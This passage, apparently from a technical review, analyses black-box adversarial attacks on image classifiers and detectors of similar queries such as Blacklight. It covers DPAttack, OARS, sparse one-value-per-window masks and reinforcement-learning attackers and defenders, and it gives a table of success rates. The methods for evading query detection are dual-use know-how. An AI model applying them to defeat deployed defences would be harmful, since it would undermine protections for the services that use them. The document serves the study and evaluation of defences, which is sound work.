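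The limit of 100 queries also partly explains why the rival attacks failed. On the same classifier without a detector, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10% of images within that limit and the best rival on 35.5%. A fuller comparison would have given the rivals the same noise or used their OARS versions.

Liu and colleagues also compared DPAttack with the Certifiable Attack, a 2024 method that searches for a distribution of adversarial images and draws its queries from it at random. Blacklight detected neither attack, and both always succeeded, with an average of 16 queries for DPAttack and 603 for the Certifiable Attack. The perturbations had average $\ell_2$ lengths of 31 and 33, well above the maximum of 19.4 under the budget of 0.05, so the task was easier than it would be under that budget. The result still counts against Lee and colleagues, who expected that existing detectors would probably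 flag the similar queries the Certifiable Attack needs.

### One changed value in every window

Lee and colleagues evade Blacklight with an even simpler change. They divide the row of pixel values into consecutive blocks as long as Blacklight's window, choose one value at random in each block, and raise or lower it by the width of a bin, so the secret salt gives no protection. They apply a new random mask of these changes to each Boundary Attack query. An attacker who has worked out the bin width and window length does not need OARS's long search for a radius.

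The masks leave some of Blacklight's overlapping windows unchanged, because a window that straddles two blocks can miss the altered value in both. With windows of 20 values, about one in six is unchanged. For two queries with different masks, only about one window in 30 is left unchanged by both, far below the half that Blacklight requires for a match.

The Blacklight paper reports no success with nearly the same attack, but most of the patterns it tested altered about four values per window. Choosing independently at random in each block gives a practically unlimited supply of masks with one change per block. On CIFAR-10, such a mask has an $\ell_2$ length of about 2.4, half that of a typical change in the earlier test.

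Lee and colleagues show one adversarial image and state that the attack evades Blacklight, but they give no success rate or number of queries, so it is hard to say how well the attack works. The mask has the same vector length as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.044, close to the 0.05 that completely stopped the Boundary Attack in the Blacklight paper. Sparse changes may disrupt the attack less than noise of the same length. Moving each chosen value by only half a bin, which would halve the length, worked about 65% of the time.

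### An attack that learns its settings

All these attackers decided in advance how to disguise their queries. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) instead trained attackers to choose their settings during the attack, and trained defenders to respond. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, by trying actions and gradually favouring those that earn a higher reward.

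In each round of HopSkipJump, the attack policy sets the sampling radius, the number of gradient-estimation queries and the step length, based on a few numbers such as the current distance from the original image and the recent rate of progress. OARS also adjusts the radius, but with a search that uses only collisions. The second attack is BAGS, a version of the Boundary Attack biased towards smooth noise and towards regions where the current image and the original differ. Its policy controls two step sizes and the strength of both biases. Where these settings are not enough, the policies can also rotate, crop, flip or brighten queries, and they learn how strongly and how often to do so.

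An attacker can train such a policy without access to the classifier's gradient. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$, let $\tau$ be one complete attack, and let $\alpha_t$ be 1 if the detector flags query $t$ and 0 otherwise. With the reward $r(\tau)=\sum_t(1-\alpha_t)$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

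The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by running attacks, then make the choices in the successful ones more probable. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that this leads to the optimal evasive policy. But the reward counts only unflagged queries, so a policy that sent unrelated images would earn the maximum. Gradient ascent also guarantees at most a local optimum. The experiments used other rewards, mostly for getting closer to the original image.

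### A defence that learns its threshold

The defender compares queries from all users with a similarity encoder similar to the one from 2019. It flags a query if its encoding lies within a threshold distance of the encoding of the last query it judged to be part of an attack. The defence policy chooses this threshold anew for each query. The policy's reward rises when it catches attack queries and falls when it gives an ordinary user a wrong answer.

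A flagged query gets the classifier's second most probable class, so the attacker receives no rejection signal. But this answer may reveal more than Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assume. Their proof that detection ruins HopSkipJump relies on every flagged query appearing unsuccessful, so that the random directions average to nearly zero.

Near a boundary between the target class and one other class, returning the second most probable class always reverses the answer, so a query that should fail would appear to succeed, and vice versa. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, reversing every answer in a batch loses no information and changes only the sign of the estimated gradient. An attacker who noticed could step in the opposite direction. PredCoin avoids this problem by reversing only half of the answers. One passage of the paper suggests that the defence in the experiments may have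 returned any label other than the target, in which case the problem does not arise.

### What happened when both sides adapted

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested each combination on the same 100 targeted attacks, with up to 5,000 queries and an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, which on CIFAR-10 is slightly more than the usual normalised budget of 0.05. Half of the traffic was ordinary images with added noise. The table gives success rates for a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

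| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed threshold | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed threshold | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained earlier, no longer learning | 30% | 2% |
| Trained earlier, no longer learning | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for attacker | 5% | 23% |
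| Learning | Learning, best case for defender | 0% | 1% |
| Standard settings | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| OARS | Trained earlier on another attack | 0% | 50% |
| OARS | Retrained against OARS | 0% | 5% |

A fixed threshold stopped the attacks at their standard settings but failed against attackers who could learn. This is especially strong evidence for adaptive tests because the classifier, the detector and the images stayed the same. Standard settings can be misleading even without a defence, since tuning alone took BAGS from 5% to 100%.

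The learned defence did much better, and whichever side trained last usually had the advantage. The defence reduced accuracy for ordinary users by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Those users sent varied photographs, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about services that receive many similar images.

The learned attacks beat Blacklight far more often than OARS did, but the test put OARS at a disadvantage. Blacklight returned misleading labels instead of rejecting queries, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had OARS treat every answer other than the target class as a rejection. HopSkipJump needs many of these non-target answers near the decision boundary to estimate a gradient, and OARS would have discarded them as collisions. The result still shows that an attacker can evade Blacklight without ever seeing a rejection.

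Transformations helped BAGS more than HopSkipJump when the defence was no longer learning. Every BAGS query is a candidate for a better adversarial example, whereas most HopSkipJump queries are used only to estimate the gradient, and those gradient queries were the most exposed to similarity detection. On MNIST, where the policies did not at first need transformations against the learned defence, HopSkipJump succeeded about as often as BAGS (36% versus 39%).

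The two rows in which both sides learn come from the same experiment. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried up to 30 combinations of training settings and rewards, then reported the best outcome for each side. HopSkipJump's range of 1% to 23% therefore shows how much training outcomes can vary, and neither end is a reliable forecast. The limit of 5,000 queries applies only to the finished policy. An attacker would first have to train it, either with many more queries to the real service or on an imitation of the defence.
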